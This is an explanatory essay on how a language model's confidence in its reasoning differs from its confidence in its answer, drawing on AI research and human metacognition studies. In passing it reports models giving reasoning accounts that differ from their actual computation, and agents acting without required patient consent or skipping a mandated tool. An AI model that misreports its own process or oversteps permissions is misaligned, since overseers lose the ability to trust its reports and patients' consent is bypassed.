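# A language model's sense that its reasoning was sound and its confidence in the answer

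## Two judgments about a piece of reasoning

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, often by asking people how sure they are of an answer. In the last few years, researchers have begun asking similar questions of language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that the field has no clear definition of metacognition in a language model. Below, a "sense", in a person or a model, means a signal that affects reports or behaviour, whether or not any experience accompanies it.

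Anyone who has finished a problem can judge whether the work was done well and whether the answer is right. Proust's encyclopedia entry *Metacognition* (2025) lists the corresponding human feelings separately. Feelings of error, incoherence and confusion concern the process, while feelings of being right or wrong concern the result. The two judgments usually agree, because good work tends to produce right answers, but someone can judge the work sound and still doubt the answer, or trust the answer despite finding flaws in the work.

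Take a square room whose sides are exactly 4 metres long, and four people who each want its floor area.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** | Measures each side twice, reads 4.0 m, multiplies: 16 m² | Does the same with a misprinted tape, reads 4.2 m, multiplies: 17.64 m² |
| **Flawed process** | Adds up all four sides, mistaking perimeter for area: 16 | Adds two of the sides: 8 |

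The person who added up four sides got the right answer by luck, because a square with 4-metre sides has a perimeter of 16 metres and an area of 16 square metres.

*Process soundness* means that the steps were valid and complete for the task, whatever answer they led to. Whether a sound process would have included checking the misprinted tape therefore depends on the task. A surveyor who certifies a boundary ought to test the instrument, and skipping the test is a flaw. Someone buying carpet has done enough if they use a new tape and get two readings that agree. Their answer is wrong because the tape was misprinted, which is a fact outside their reasoning.

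A case is *matched* when a sound process gives a right answer or a flawed process gives a wrong one, and *mismatched* otherwise, as with the lucky perimeter and the misprinted tape. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions that three leading models wrote to 79 very hard physics questions, and labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. They found that 130 solutions had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer and an error, 24 had a right answer despite an error in the working, and none had a wrong answer without an error.

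That category is empty almost as a matter of logic. In a self-contained physics problem the premises are given, and valid steps from true premises lead to a true conclusion, so a wrong answer implies a false step. Sound reasoning can lead to a wrong answer only where an input may be false or where the evidence supports an answer without guaranteeing it, as in measurement, diagnosis and forecasting. Experiments that use only mathematics or textbook science will therefore contain almost no sound-but-wrong cases, except through faulty marking. Yeadon and colleagues found faulty marking too. Of 99 questions they reviewed closely, 16 had an official answer that was incorrect or unphysical. Another question, on metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The official answer used ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that chose it would lose the mark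 for reasons unrelated to its reasoning.

Of the 24 right answers with an error, only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. In eight, the model made the error in an exploratory branch or repaired it before concluding. In seven, the error concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a slip in calculation that did not affect what the question asked for. One of the two without a valid argument was about the vibrations of a violin with a mute on its bridge. The model concluded that a frequency goes down because the amplitude decreases; the frequency does go down, but for a different reason. A count of right answers with "flawed reasoning" therefore depends heavily on whether any false statement is enough or the argument itself has to fail. (*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tests models on a purpose-built set of right answers with invalid reasoning.) Soundness is also harder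 to label than correctness. The study's human annotators and its panel of AI models agreed on 95.6 per cent of final answers but on only 79.3 per cent of verdicts about whether a solution contained an error.

### How one judgment bears on the other

*Process confidence* is a person's or model's estimate that its process was sound, or P(sound). *Result confidence* is the estimate that its answer is correct, or P(correct). Every answer comes out of either a sound process or a flawed one, so the rules of probability tie the two together:

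P(correct) = P(correct | sound) × P(sound) + P(correct | flawed) × P(flawed)

Here P(correct | sound) is the probability that the answer is right given a sound process, and P(flawed) is 1 − P(sound). Two invented cases show how much the estimates can reasonably differ.

An analyst estimates the size of a crowd by counting heads in a few squares of an aerial photograph. The estimate counts as right if it is within 10 per cent of the true number. The analyst followed the standard method carefully and puts P(sound), the probability that the reasoning was sound, at 0.95. But the chosen squares may be unusually full or empty, so even a sound estimate is right only 60 per cent of the time, and an unsound one 20 per cent. The analyst's confidence in the answer should therefore be 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.58.

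A student has to find every real solution of x³ + x = 30. The student guesses 3, substitutes it, gets 27 + 3 = 30, and writes down 3 as the only solution, without a real argument that there are no others. The student gives this working a 10% chance of being complete, so P(sound) is 0.10. The answer is still very likely right, because the substitution tested it directly. If the probability that the answer is right is 0.99 when the working is sound and 0.95 when it is not, result confidence should be 0.99 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.954. The student has good reason to trust the answer more than the working, unlike the analyst, who has good reason to trust the working more.

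A rearrangement of the formula shows what drives the difference:

P(correct) = P(correct | flawed) + [P(correct | sound) − P(correct | flawed)] × P(sound)

The bracket measures how much a sound process raises the chance of a right answer. It is 0.40 for the crowd and 0.04 for the equation, where certainty that the working was flawed would lower confidence in the result only to 0.95. In the physics data from Yeadon and colleagues, all 130 solutions without an error reached the right answer, compared with 24 of the 107 with an error, so the bracket is about 0.78. On problems like those, anyone who can judge the answer can make a good guess about the work, so we should expect a strong correlation between the two judgments whether a model has two signals or one.

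The formula describes coherent estimates, but the numbers a person or model actually gives need not satisfy it. People rely on cues such as ease, which, as Proust notes, can create an illusion of correctness in hurried reasoning. A model's numbers may have equally indirect sources.

Most studies of language models measure confidence in the answer alone. A typical prompt, from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), shows a model a question and its own earlier answer, and asks it to rate how likely the answer is to be correct by choosing one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It doesn't ask how the model reached the answer. A confidence judgment also depends on when the model makes it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the probability of a correct answer given only the question from the probability given the question, the reasoning and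 the answer. A model that states its confidence before it starts can judge only the difficulty of the problem, because it hasn't done any reasoning yet.

### How a model produces text

A language model first splits its input into *tokens*, which may be whole words or fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, drawing partly on the vectors of earlier tokens but never on those of later ones. The vectors at each layer and each token are the model's *hidden states*. A last step converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next.

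When someone asks a model how sure it is of an answer it has just given, the model can draw only on its trained weights, the text so far, and the hidden states it computes from that text. It has no separate record of having worked carefully, so any process confidence it has must come from those sources.

### Three things that "process" can mean

For a language model, "process" can refer to the *reasoning trace*, which is the text the model writes while working towards an answer, or to the computation in the network that produces each token. For an agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a calculator or a messaging system, it can also refer to the series of actions it takes.

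A model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. Two parallel paths in the network, one estimating the total and the other finding its exact last digit, combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. Every step of that explanation is valid arithmetic, but the network used a different method. In another test, Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, and the researchers found no sign of such a calculation. This is weaker evidence because their method captures only a fraction of what the network computes.

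More generally, a trace can leave out or distort information that influenced the answer, as *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) assumes. The model's hidden states can also indicate its answer before the trace does. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a model's final answer from its hidden states partway through the trace. On questions that mostly needed recall, the classifier could often predict the answer long before a second model, reading only the text, could detect that the first had settled on one. On harder science questions, the classifier and the second model improved at more similar rates. So some of the written reasoning may contribute little to the answer, and the amount that does so varies with the task.

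When a model acts as an agent, its actions can also be judged by whether it followed the required procedure. Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026), in *BABA-Bench*, had 14 models handle simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, for instance by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and ordering it. At each action, the simulation checked whether the agent had the permission and evidence it needed. Agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke the procedure in 254 of those 921 (28 per cent). In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a permission it needed, most often the patient's consent. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success". It differs from the violin case because an agent can reason correctly about how to get the walker and still have no right to send the patient's records.

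*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined agents that were instructed to use a calculator tool for all arithmetic. In one run, the agent wrote that $248 plus $259 makes $507 without calling the tool. The sum and the written step are correct, but the agent's action was faulty because it skipped the required tool call. Neither the text nor the log of tool calls shows whether the computation that produced "507" was reliable.

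Evidence about one of these processes does not settle questions about the others. If a model's hidden states carried a signal for valid written steps, that would not show whether the network had reached its answer by those steps, or whether the same signal would respond to a missing consent form.

### What researchers can measure

*Verbal confidence* is what a model states, in words or as a number, when asked how confident it is. Researchers can also measure confidence from the probabilities the model assigns as it writes. A *token log-probability* is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to a piece of text as it produced it. If an answer consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the whole answer has probability 0.45 and log-probability −0.80. Steyvers and Peters (2025) explain in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that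 researchers can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D for a multiple-choice question. Free text is harder to interpret, because a low value can mean doubt about the answer or merely that the probability was split among several good wordings.

There are two standard ways to score any such number. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In an example from Steyvers and Peters, the confidence of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had an AUROC of 0.778 on a multiple-choice test, which means that a random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one about 78 per cent of the time. *Calibration* is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 75 per cent confidence are right 75 per cent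 of the time. A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that gets half its answers right and always gives 50 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.5. If the same model gave 91 per cent confidence for every right answer and 90 per cent for every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1, but it would be badly overconfident.

To find signals that never reach the output, researchers look at the model's hidden states, which are vectors of numbers. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from these vectors. In its basic form, it multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) states that if a probe predicts the property well on new examples, the information is there in an easily readable form. If the probe fails, the information may still be there. Boppana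 and colleagues found that linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance at predicting the final answer, whereas probes that pooled many tokens succeeded.

Even when a probe succeeds, the model may never use the information the probe found. *Activation patching* tests whether it does by replacing hidden states in one run with those from another to see what changes. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts. A model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then reruns the Colosseum prompt, but replaces the hidden state at one layer and one token with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that state was enough to change the answer, and if it still answers "Rome", the relevant information lay elsewhere. Researchers could likewise copy hidden states from a run with a valid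 reasoning step into a run with an invalid one, and test whether the model's stated confidence in its work changes.

### When two signals count as separable

A measure can score well against labels of soundness without detecting soundness itself. Yeadon and colleagues calculated how well a rule would detect flawed reasoning if it used only whether the final answer was right. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions it catches and the share of error-free ones it passes, was 0.888. For a yes-or-no score, that figure is also the AUROC. Yet the rule misses all 24 solutions that contain an error but reach the right answer, because it doesn't use the reasoning.

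Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, proposes a stricter test from psychology. Two parts of a mental process are separate if one experimental factor changes part A but not part B, and another changes B but not A. Applied to the two judgments here, this gives two requirements. First, each kind of confidence must respond to changes in what it judges, whether the reasoning or the answer, when the other is held fixed. Process confidence should fall when a valid argument is replaced by an invalid one for the same answer, and result confidence should fall when the answer becomes doubtful but the reasoning is as good as before. Second, it must be possible to change each kind of confidence without changing the other, either by altering the evidence or by intervening on hidden states.

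The square room example allows both manipulations. Replacing "multiply the sides" with "add up the sides" leaves the answer at 16 but makes the argument invalid. If the careful measurer is told that the tape was misprinted, their confidence in 17.64 should drop while their confidence in the procedure stays the same. The measurer has to be told, because they can't adjust their confidence for a misprint they have no way of detecting.

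A person who discovers a flaw in the argument for 16 has good reason to doubt 16 as well, as the probability formula shows, so a fall in result confidence would not show that the two judgments are one. A better test gives independent evidence for the answer, as the student's substitution did. The bracket is then small, and a coherent judge should barely change its result confidence when the argument turns out to be flawed. If a model's result confidence still falls as far as its process confidence, a single general impression of quality looks like the better explanation. A manipulation that moves process confidence but not result confidence is also not enough to show that the judgments are separate, because the question about the result might only be a less sensitive measure.

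Two signals can be separable even if they share the same neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small networks on several tasks and tried to disable one task while sparing another. In one type of network, switching off the neurons that seemed most specialised for a task did so much collateral damage that it outweighed any selective effect, and their index of double dissociation, which accounts for both, was 0.00. When they instead removed directions in the space of hidden states, which are combinations of activity across many shared neurons, the index rose to 0.47. A search for two confidence signals could therefore miss both if it looked only for specialised neurons.

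## The cues behind people's feeling that an answer is right

People can't inspect their own thinking to see whether it worked. Most psychologists think people instead infer how well they are doing from *cues*, such as how fast an answer came or how familiar the topic seems. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, review the evidence for this account in reasoning and problem solving, and conclude that confidence is only as reliable as the cues behind it.

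In one experiment, participants saw a problem, such as an anagram or an equation, followed by a proposed solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. They accepted solutions that appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem more often than solutions that appeared after 150 or 300 milliseconds, whether the solutions were right or wrong. The delay had no bearing on correctness, so participants were presumably responding to how smoothly the solution followed the problem.

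If people judge their work and their answer from the same cues, the two judgments will rise and fall together even when they should differ. It therefore matters what each cue is evidence of. Speed, for example, is a feature of the work, but people mostly seem to use it to judge the answer.

### Feelings and beliefs

Koriat, Nussinson and colleagues, in *Information-Based and Experience-Based Metacognitive Judgments*, distinguish judgments based on feelings from those based on beliefs. An *experience-based* judgment uses a feeling that is a by-product of doing the task, such as the feeling that the answer came easily. The person usually can't say what produced the feeling, and the judgment is accurate only if answers that come more easily are more likely to be right. An *information-based* judgment is a deliberate inference from the person's beliefs, such as "I am not very good at geography",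 and is accurate only if those beliefs are true.

People often fail to use beliefs that they hold. In one study that Koriat and colleagues describe, learners predicted how much of some material they would remember, and their predictions didn't depend on how far off the test was. They expected to recall about 50 per cent after a week but recalled less than 20 per cent. Although everyone knows that memories fade, the learners based their predictions on how easy the material was to take in at the time, which the date of the test doesn't affect.

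Koriat and colleagues then tested how confident people are when feelings and beliefs could affect confidence in opposite directions. Participants answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as how old Abraham was when Isaac was born, wrote down reasons for their choice, and then rated the chance that it was correct on a scale from 1 to 19. Some could list as many reasons as they liked, and they were more confident when they gave more reasons. Among the 30 people in the second experiment who gave one reason for some questions and two for others, mean confidence was 10.7 with one reason and 13.7 with two. The other group had to list exactly one or four reasons, and they were *less* confident after listing four.

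Koriat and colleagues suggest that a fourth reason adds evidence but is hard to find, and that the effort outweighed the evidence. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. A fourth reason that is hard to find may be a bad one, and trouble finding it is fair evidence that few good reasons exist. The group required to produce reasons also had only 20 members.

Participants wrote down their reasons after choosing an answer, so the list may not describe how they chose. It is better seen as a measure of how much support they could find for the answer than as a cue to the quality of the process. Beliefs can be relevant to judging either the process or the answer. For example, "I always forget to carry the 1" is a reason to doubt the working, while "the last three answers were all C" is at most a reason to doubt the answer.

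### The two-response procedure

Most of what psychologists know about confidence in a first answer comes from a method that Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook introduced in 2011. It separates what a person thinks immediately from what they think after reflection.

1. The participant reads a problem and gives the first answer that comes to mind, as fast as possible. The time this takes serves as the measure of *answer fluency*, the ease with which the answer came.
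2. The participant rates how right that answer feels. This is the *feeling of rightness*.
3. The problem appears again, and the participant can think about it for as long as they like. The experimenter records this rethinking time.
4. The participant gives a final answer, which may or may not be the same as the first.
5. The participant rates their confidence in the final answer.

The method assumes that an intuition has two parts, a choice and a judgment of how right the choice feels (Thompson, 2010, in *Instinct vs Reason*). It also assumes that the first answer participants give is the first one that came to mind. Ackerman and Thompson note that experimenters usually ask participants to confirm this, and often add a deadline or a second task that occupies their attention. Giving a quick answer first does not seem to change the final one.

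The 2011 study used four tasks, with 48 to 128 participants on each. Two involved "if … then" arguments and one involved syllogisms. The fourth used base-rate problems, in which a description of a person suggests one group but another is more likely given the size of each group. For example, a quiet man who loves poetry, picked at random from 995 builders and 5 librarians, is probably a builder. On all four tasks, faster first answers felt more right. When the feeling was weak, participants thought longer and changed their answer more often.

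Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, found the same pattern in two experiments with 40 students each. The students judged whether the conclusions of 48 short arguments followed from their premises. One argument was that if an animal is a tiger, it eats meat, and if it eats meat, it is a carnivore, so if it is a tiger, it is a carnivore. The students also rated from 1 to 7 how likely their first response was to be correct. The experimenters slowed the computer mouse on half the trials.

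| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between time to start answering and feeling of rightness | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Correlation between feeling of rightness and rethinking time | −0.44 | −0.42 |
| Feeling of rightness when the answer later changed / stayed the same | 3.86 / 5.35 | 3.36 / 4.64 |
| Rethinking time when the answer changed / stayed the same | 20.1 s / 11.4 s | 18.8 s / 12.2 s |
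| Feeling of rightness with a normal / slowed mouse | 5.12 / 5.10 | 4.57 / 4.48 |

The correlation of −0.17 in the first row means that the time people took to start answering accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in how right their answers felt, so confidence depends on more than speed. This relationship was much weaker than the one between the feeling and what happened next.

*Rethinking fast and slow*, a commentary on the use of response times, takes the link between people's feeling that an answer is right and the time they spend rethinking it as evidence that the feeling helps to determine how much they deliberate. That may well be true, but the correlations can't establish it, because a hard problem could produce a slow first answer, a weak feeling of rightness and more time rethinking even if the feeling had no effect.

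The second look also raised accuracy only slightly, from 59.7 to 61.9 per cent in the first experiment and from 60.7 to 63.4 per cent in the second. Guessing would give 50 per cent in both. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper labels an example argument about butterflies and rabbits valid when it is invalid, and one about puppies and snakes invalid when it is valid. If the answers were scored with the same mistakes, many of the marks are wrong. The times and ratings in the table don't depend on the scoring.

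People may stop thinking about a problem before they are sure of the answer. Ackerman and Thompson describe studies in which participants rated their confidence every few seconds while they worked. Confidence tended to rise with time, but participants also became willing to answer with less of it. Some gave final answers with as little as 20 per cent confidence, even when they could have replied "I don't know".

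### Which kind of ease matters

The time between seeing a problem and clicking on an answer includes reading, thinking and moving a hand, and ease at any of these points could make an answer feel right. The slowed mouse tested the last of these by adding about three seconds to each first response, after the student had settled on an answer. Slow-mouse answers did not feel less right, as they should have if people judged their answers by the total time they took. The data from the first experiment were nearly six times as probable if the slowed mouse had no effect on the feeling as if it had one, and the data from the second were nearly three times as probable.

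So the speed that matters seems to be the speed of finding the answer. But with 40 participants, each experiment could reliably detect only effects of medium size or larger. The students had also been told about the mouse, so they may have noticed the delay and discounted it. In memory research, a less obvious nuisance does affect people's predictions. Stewart and colleagues report that people who wrote down words with their weaker hand expected to remember fewer of them, although they remembered just as many.

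To test whether ease of reading affects the feeling of rightness, Thompson and colleagues (2013) made some problems hard to read. Answer fluency again predicted the feeling of rightness, but ease of reading had no effect on it. Participants did spend longer on the hard-to-read problems, so people seem able to slow down without becoming less sure of their answer. This counts against a theory in which the feeling of rightness alone determines how long they think.

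In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Someone who answers in two seconds may take the speed as a sign that the problem was easy, and so that the answer is right. But the speed is also good evidence that they didn't check the answer. Speed could therefore reasonably raise result confidence and lower process confidence at the same time. Whether it does so in practice is an open question, because these experimenters asked only for a rating of the answer.

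### Agreement among considerations

Koriat's self-consistency model (2012) offers an explanation of why some answers feel right. In the model's simplest case, a question with two options, someone who doesn't know the answer outright recalls a few considerations, such as associations, hunches and half-remembered facts. They choose the option that most of these favour, and their confidence depends on how strongly the considerations agree. In effect, they are estimating how likely they would be to make the same choice again with a fresh set of considerations. They also decide faster when the considerations agree, which would explain why people tend to be more confident in answers they reach quickly.

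People in one culture have read and heard much the same things, so they draw on similar pools of considerations. Suppose they are asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, and 70 per cent of the considerations in the pool favour Sydney because it is bigger and more famous. Each person draws three considerations at random.

| Considerations drawn | Probability | Choice | Share that agree with the choice |
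|---|---|---|---|
| Three for Sydney | 0.343 | Sydney | 100% |
| Two for Sydney, one for Canberra | 0.441 | Sydney | 67% |
| One for Sydney, two for Canberra | 0.189 | Canberra | 67% |
| Three for Canberra | 0.027 | Canberra | 100% |

About 78 per cent of people wrongly choose Sydney as Australia's capital, and on average 81 per cent of their considerations agree with their choice. For the 22 per cent who correctly choose Canberra, the average is 71 per cent, because they rarely draw three considerations that all favour Canberra. If confidence follows agreement, people who choose Sydney will be more confident on average than people who choose Canberra.

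If the pool favoured the right answer by the same margin, the numbers in the table would stay the same, but the people who were right would be the more confident ones. Koriat calls this the *consensuality principle*: confidence follows how popular an answer is, and follows correctness only when the popular answer is correct. In a 2008 study of general-knowledge questions, Koriat found that when most people got a question wrong, confidence was higher in the wrong answer than in the right one.

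The model is limited, at least in this simple form, because it gives every consideration equal weight. For someone who has toured the parliament building in Canberra, that memory will outweigh three vague associations with the Opera House. Researchers also can't observe the considerations directly and have to infer them from choices, response times and ratings.

Agreement among considerations is a cue about the result, and it doesn't show whether any of them is a good reason. For example, three considerations that favour Sydney may all come from the fact that Sydney is famous. Output consistency, which is how consistently a language model gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly, has the same weakness.

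### Sudden solutions

Some answers seem to arrive all at once, with a feeling of "aha". Many researchers have treated that feeling as the mark of a genuine insight, so they often discarded wrong solutions without asking how they had felt. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, included the wrong solutions. They showed 70 students short videos of magic tricks and asked them to work out how each was done. The students got no feedback on whether their solutions were correct. After each solution, they rated on scales from 0 to 100 whether they had had an aha moment, how suddenly the solution had come and how certain they were that it was right.

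The students proposed 1,778 solutions, and 36.8 per cent were right. Certainty averaged 70.6 for right solutions and 56.1 for wrong ones, and aha ratings averaged 66.5 and 52.3. Right solutions also came faster, after 35.8 seconds on average compared with 42.5. So the feeling carried some information, but 417 of the 1,124 wrong solutions (37 per cent) had a higher aha rating than the average right one. If about half of the 654 right solutions were also above that average, then more than half of the solutions with such high ratings were wrong, because wrong solutions were more common and the feeling was only somewhat stronger for right ones.

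Danek and Wiley told participants that people feel fairly confident in an aha moment without checking, so some of the link between aha and certainty was built into the instructions. The raters also counted a solution as wrong if it lacked a key element, so some "false" insights may have been genuine insights into part of a trick.

Unusually, the study includes a question about the process, namely whether the solution came in steps or all at once. People who said that a solution came all at once tended to be surer of it, with a correlation of 0.41 between suddenness and certainty. But they were rating how the process felt, not whether it was sound. Someone whose solution arrives all at once has no steps to inspect, which on the face of it should make them less able to vouch for the work, whatever they think of the answer.

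### When ease is a good guide

People presumably learned to rely on ease because it usually works, though experiments with trick questions can make relying on it seem foolish. Esser, Lustig and Haider (2022), in *High fluency can improve recognition sensitivity based on learned metacognitive expectations*, point out that we process things quickly when we have met them often, so ease is normally a fair sign that we know something. Koriat and colleagues cite several studies in which faster answers to general-knowledge questions were more often correct. The magic tricks show the same tendency.

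The consensuality principle suggests that ease predicts accuracy on a set of questions if the answers that come easily to people are mostly right, as they are for most of what people need to know in daily life. Ease fails as a cue on questions chosen because the easy answer is wrong, such as the bat-and-ball problem. We therefore can't judge how good the cue is in general from an experiment that uses only such questions, or from one that uses only ordinary trivia, where ease is a good cue.

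A feeling of ease can also have the wrong source. Thompson and Morsanyi argue that ease is a poor guide to how difficult a problem is. Ackerman and Thompson give the example of two scrambled versions of "whine". People expect HIWEN to be easier to solve than HNWEI because they can pronounce it, but pronounceable anagrams are harder. Familiar subject matter similarly makes people more confident in their reasoning, although it can make the reasoning worse by bringing in what they already believe, as in belief bias. Pronounceability and familiarity are features of the problem, and neither is evidence that the reasoning was sound or the answer right.

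People can learn when to trust a feeling of ease. In an experiment by Esser and colleagues, participants pressed keys in response to shapes on a screen, without being told that the shapes' positions followed a repeating sequence of 12. The shapes came at a steady rhythm in some blocks, which felt fluent, and at irregular intervals in others. Later the participants had to tell the old sequence from new ones, and they did this better when the rhythm was steady. If they had taken fluency itself as a sign of familiarity, they would also have called more sequences "old" at the steady rhythm, but they didn't. They had met both rhythms in training, so they apparently knew that a steady rhythm didn't mean a sequence was old, and could attend to finer cues such as how well they anticipated the next position. The analysis covered only 26 people, and recognising a sequence is very different from checking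 an argument, but the result counts against the view that ease always misleads.

Richardson and Ball (2024), in *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework*, add that people combine several cues in one judgment, and that researchers still know little about how much weight people give each cue or how the weights change from task to task.

### Doubt after a wrong answer

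People who fall for a tempting wrong answer are usually a little less sure of it than they are of an easy right one, which suggests that ease is not the only cue. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) studied this in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, using questions such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people say two and don't notice that Noah, not Moses, built the Ark.

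In their first experiment, 100 people answered 20 trivia questions, half of which were distorted by an impostor like Moses. Participants first had to answer within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, which left little room for deliberation, and could then reconsider. They correctly chose "This question can't be answered in this form" as their first answer to only 20.4 per cent of the distorted questions. Their confidence averaged 72.1 per cent when they answered a distorted question wrongly, compared with 90.3 per cent when they answered an undistorted question correctly.

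Beucler and colleagues call this difference *error sensitivity*, and argue that the correct idea, Noah, is active in people's minds even while they answer "two". The difference was smaller for the strongest illusions, which would make sense if a convincing substitute leaves the correct idea less active.

The finding is less striking when people who corrected themselves are separated from those who didn't. People who gave a wrong first answer and then corrected it had been far less sure from the start. Those who stuck with the wrong answer had been only slightly less confident than people who got an undistorted question right, and that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out "Don't know" responses. So most of the doubt may have come from people who were already starting to notice the problem. There is also a simpler possible explanation than error detection.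 Moses fits the Ark a little less well than Noah does, so the question is a little harder to process, which could lower confidence without anyone registering a mistake.

Research on other tasks suggests that conflict between two possible answers is a cue. *The influence of conflict monitoring on meta-reasoning and response times* reports two experiments with base-rate problems, which describe a person and give the sizes of the groups the person might belong to. When the description and the numbers pointed to different groups, people were slower and less confident, whichever answer they gave. Even those who answered correctly felt this doubt, so it came from the problem. People who feel it know that the other answer has something in its favor, which is useful, but they haven't necessarily found a fault in their own reasoning.

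Other studies suggest that people are less aware of their errors. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) found that people who rely on intuition judge their own performance less accurately than people who reason more analytically. Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, gave 169 students seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers and asked them afterwards how many they had got right. Among the weaker students, tempting errors predicted overestimation more strongly than other errors did. Since any error a student doesn't suspect leads to overestimation, this difference suggests that students were less likely to suspect the tempting ones.

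These results are compatible with error sensitivity. People can be less confident in wrong answers than in right ones and still be badly calibrated, as when they are 72 per cent confident in answers that are all wrong.

Richardson and Ball say monitoring covers both how well a process is unfolding and how good the outcome seems. Participants in these experiments rated only the outcome, not whether they had reasoned well. Koriat and colleagues asked how likely the chosen answer was to be correct, and Stewart and colleagues, Danek and Wiley, and Beucler and colleagues asked much the same thing.

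The closest thing to such a question in this literature is the *feeling of error*, which Ackerman and Thompson define as the experience that something went wrong and an error was made. People report it more strongly after wrong answers than after right ones, both on puzzles like the bat and ball and when judging whether one number lies exactly halfway between two others. Ackerman and Thompson say it is not yet clear whether this is a separate feeling or just the low end of a single scale of certainty. Comparing right and wrong answers can't settle this, because certainty would also be lower after wrong ones. A better test would be to study people who notice a slip but have checked the answer independently, as the student with the cubic equation did. If they report a strong feeling of error but remain sure of the answer, a single scale can't explain it.

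## How people let the conclusion decide whether the reasoning was good

When people judge how well someone else argued or made a decision, their verdict depends heavily on the result. This happens even when researchers ask about the process directly and show all of it, so that nobody has to guess at its quality from speed or ease.

### Belief bias

A *syllogism* is an argument in which two premises about three categories lead to a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. *Belief bias* is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable and to reject it because its conclusion is not. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, measured it by crossing validity with believability. One set of their problems, lightly reworded, looks like this:

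| | Believable conclusion: some addictive things are not cigarettes | Unbelievable conclusion: some cigarettes are not addictive |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. |
| **Invalid** | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. |

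The top left argument is valid because the cheap addictive things can't be cigarettes if no cigarettes are cheap. The argument below it has the same true conclusion, but it doesn't follow from the premises. Suppose that cheap cigarettes existed but expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. Both premises would be true, but the conclusion would be false.

These are mismatched cases of both kinds. The bottom left argument is a flawed process with a right answer, and the top right one is a sound process with a wrong answer, which is possible because at least one of its premises is false. (Logicians would call the top right argument valid but unsound for that reason. Process soundness, as defined earlier, concerns only the steps.)

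In the first experiment, 24 students each read four short passages that contained the premises, one for each type of argument and each on a different topic. They had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. Two more experiments, with 64 and 32 students, checked for other explanations. The percentages of conclusions that students accepted were:

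| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

Across valid and invalid arguments, students in the first experiment accepted 92 per cent of believable conclusions and 27 per cent of unbelievable ones, a difference of 65 points. Across believable and unbelievable conclusions, they accepted 69 per cent of valid arguments and 50 per cent of invalid ones, a difference of only 19 points. Belief and validity showed an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one depended on the other. Validity made no difference when the conclusion was believable, but raised acceptance by 38 points when it was unbelievable.

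Logic had a larger effect in the later experiments, averaging about 35 points, compared with 39 and 50 for belief. In the third experiment, the instructions stressed that students should say yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage. The bias remained large, so it wasn't just a misunderstanding of the task. The interaction between logic and belief was smaller, however, and fell just short of statistical significance.

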